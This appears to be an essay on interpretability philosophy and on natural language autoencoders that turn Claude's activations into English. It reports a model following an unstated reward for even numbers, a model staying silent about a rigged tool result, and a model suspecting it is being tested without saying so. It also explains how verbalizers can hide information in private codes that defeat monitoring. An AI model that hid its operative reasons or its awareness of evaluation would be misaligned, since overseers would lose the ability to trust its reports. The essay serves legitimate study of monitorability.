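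Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that several explanations may be acceptable if each helps us predict and control the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This reply is enough for many purposes. Every correct explanation of the XOR network implies that changing either input reverses the output. Likewise, a loan applicant who wants to know whether lower debts would have changed the decision doesn't need to know exactly how the network combined her debts with her income.

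The reply is less helpful when a stated reason describes an intermediate step, such as Haiku's statement that it had carried a 1. If explanations with and without a carry both passed every test, we would have no good grounds for calling that statement false.

Until someone applies stricter tests, this result shows underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. The researchers had every weight and activation of a tiny network, so they had nothing left to measure, but they hadn't applied every possible test. Joshi and colleagues, who cite Quine and Davidson, say that evidence picks out only a class of explanations that the tests so far can't tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. For networks, Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test that would require an explanation to account for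 all the internal states and to justify leaving any component out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think a network's computations already contain a definite explanation of its behaviour, and that a human explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches those computations step by step. The network does perform only one sequence of arithmetic operations, but a list of multiplications isn't much use as an explanation. To compare that list with the method "at least one, but not both", somebody has to decide which activations count as "at least one". If several such decisions passed even the strictest tests, there might be no fact about which method the network was using, though there would still be a fact about which changes to its inputs or activations would change its output.

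### Turning activations into English

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt, and people have to name the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a quicker method whose output looks rather like the thought log Chalmers proposed. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that description.

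Training rewards the pair for making the recovered activation *ĥ* close to the original *h*. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The pairs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

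Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. To keep descriptions in ordinary English, they first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, then penalise the verbalizer if its writing moves too far from that style.

The researchers tested the method on a rhyming couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 ended the second line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only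 about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Another of their experiments concerns a reason the model didn't state. A user asked Opus for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the verbalizer's descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered Opus's activation to match. Opus then gave odd numbers more often. Unlike the edit to the couplet, this edit didn't introduce the word the model went on to write.

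Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also check their findings by other methods. In one case, they gave Opus a problem whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. In another case, an early version of Opus sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

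### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it is right about what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims, first that a state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, deleting the second won't affect the score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class will affect the score only if the new words change the reconstruction.

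They're right about the score. The edited descriptions provide better evidence, because the researchers also observed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld reply that the reward experiment may have worked like a new instruction saying even numbers were penalised. The altered state could be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. This leaves open what attitude the model had. But Opus always gave an odd number when the system prompt was missing, so the prompt with the reward formula changed its answer whichever description of the state is correct.

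The objection is more serious when researchers want to know what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned tests more often for transcripts of real tests than for ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld think the same pattern would appear if the model's state merely tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formats.

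In 50 ordinary coding transcripts, the method detected awareness of testing in two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions may therefore sometimes reflect testing as a topic rather than a suspicion of being tested. Researchers could investigate this using real requests that look like exam questions and tests that look like ordinary requests, so the problem is again underdetermination.

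### False details and private codes

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean history, for example, the verbalizer named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than specific claims, and to trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how well the reconstructor distinguished true descriptions from false ones, treating the verbalizer's own description as true. The reconstructor matched the activation with this description rather than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. There were only 35 of these comparisons, so the result isn't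 clearly better than chance.

More training may make the false details worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four pairs that Anthropic released, the source text either contradicted or did not support more than three quarters of the claims. Even so, a separate model that read only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. A claim that the source doesn't support could still be true of the computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore calls such a claim "implausible" instead of false, even when the verbalizer describes a baking recipe as a text about dogs.

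A false sentence can carry information through a private code. If the verbalizer always calls a story's blue key a red lamp, a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to recover the blue key from "red lamp". Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found similar codes in all five standard training runs on artificial scenes with known contents. A separately trained reconstructor depended much less on the coded words but still used the true ones.

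In Quine's terms, the pair had its own translation manual. "Red lamp" is false in English but true under the pair's convention. The separate reconstructor helps expose this convention because it doesn't share it.

Researchers haven't found such codes in the released pairs they tested. Denamganaï had another model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning, and this hardly affected the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got similar results when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. Dingeto found a different problem in a released pair for a Qwen model. The descriptions captured the general subject well, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of their specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed much of the information Dingeto knew the activations contained.

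### Attempts to improve the descriptions

Lek and colleagues try to fix the original method's reward, which depends on how close the reconstructor's single guess comes to the activation. Suppose the activation could point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is the same central point as the average of all four directions, so the best single guess doesn't improve. Their alternative rewards a description for narrowing the range of possible activations, even if the average stays the same. It kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of unsupported claims.

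Dingeto changes the model instead. During training, small added components have to recover chosen facts from the model's activations, which encourages the model to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial scenes, the private codes disappeared and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly, but in a small pretrained language model, a new verbalizer did so less than half the time. This approach also produces a different, more readable model, so researchers can't use it to learn why an existing model made a past decision.

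In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave the verbalizer activations from several layers and earlier positions. For a short time at the end of training, they also used another model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. The descriptions became more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

One of their tests is directly about operative reasons. They showed a Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with a square beside each correct option, then a final question with a square beside a wrong one. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. A changed answer showed that the square had caused the mistake. They then had another model read a description of Qwen's activation at the last square and judge whether the square had influenced the answer.

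Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes that helped with other tests didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. If so, a better translation of the activations wouldn't reveal whether the hint was the operative reason. The researchers could find out by removing the square, which is how they got the test's correct answers.

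### Whether interpretation ever ends

A verbalizer's description is another text that appears to explain what a network is doing, so we have to interpret it too. It might report what the activation represents, or it might imitate the summaries that the verbalizer first trained on. It is also a kind of presentation, because training rewarded its effect on one reader, the reconstructor. If researchers used a third model to explain the verbalizer, they would have to interpret that model's explanation too, and so on indefinitely.

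Quine stopped a similar regress by taking some language at face value. Researchers can do better when they can use a description to predict something they can check without another description. For example, researchers who changed Haiku's Texas features didn't need a theory of what those features meant to see that it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". They had to interpret the features to choose the intervention, but a wrong interpretation would probably have led them to expect a different answer.

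Some descriptions lead to less definite predictions. Suppose a verbalizer outputs that the lender's model wants to protect the lender. If the model always did what a careful loan officer would do, its behaviour would fit both that description and a rival one, that the model wants to write what such an officer would write. Researchers couldn't tell which was right by getting another description of the same activation.
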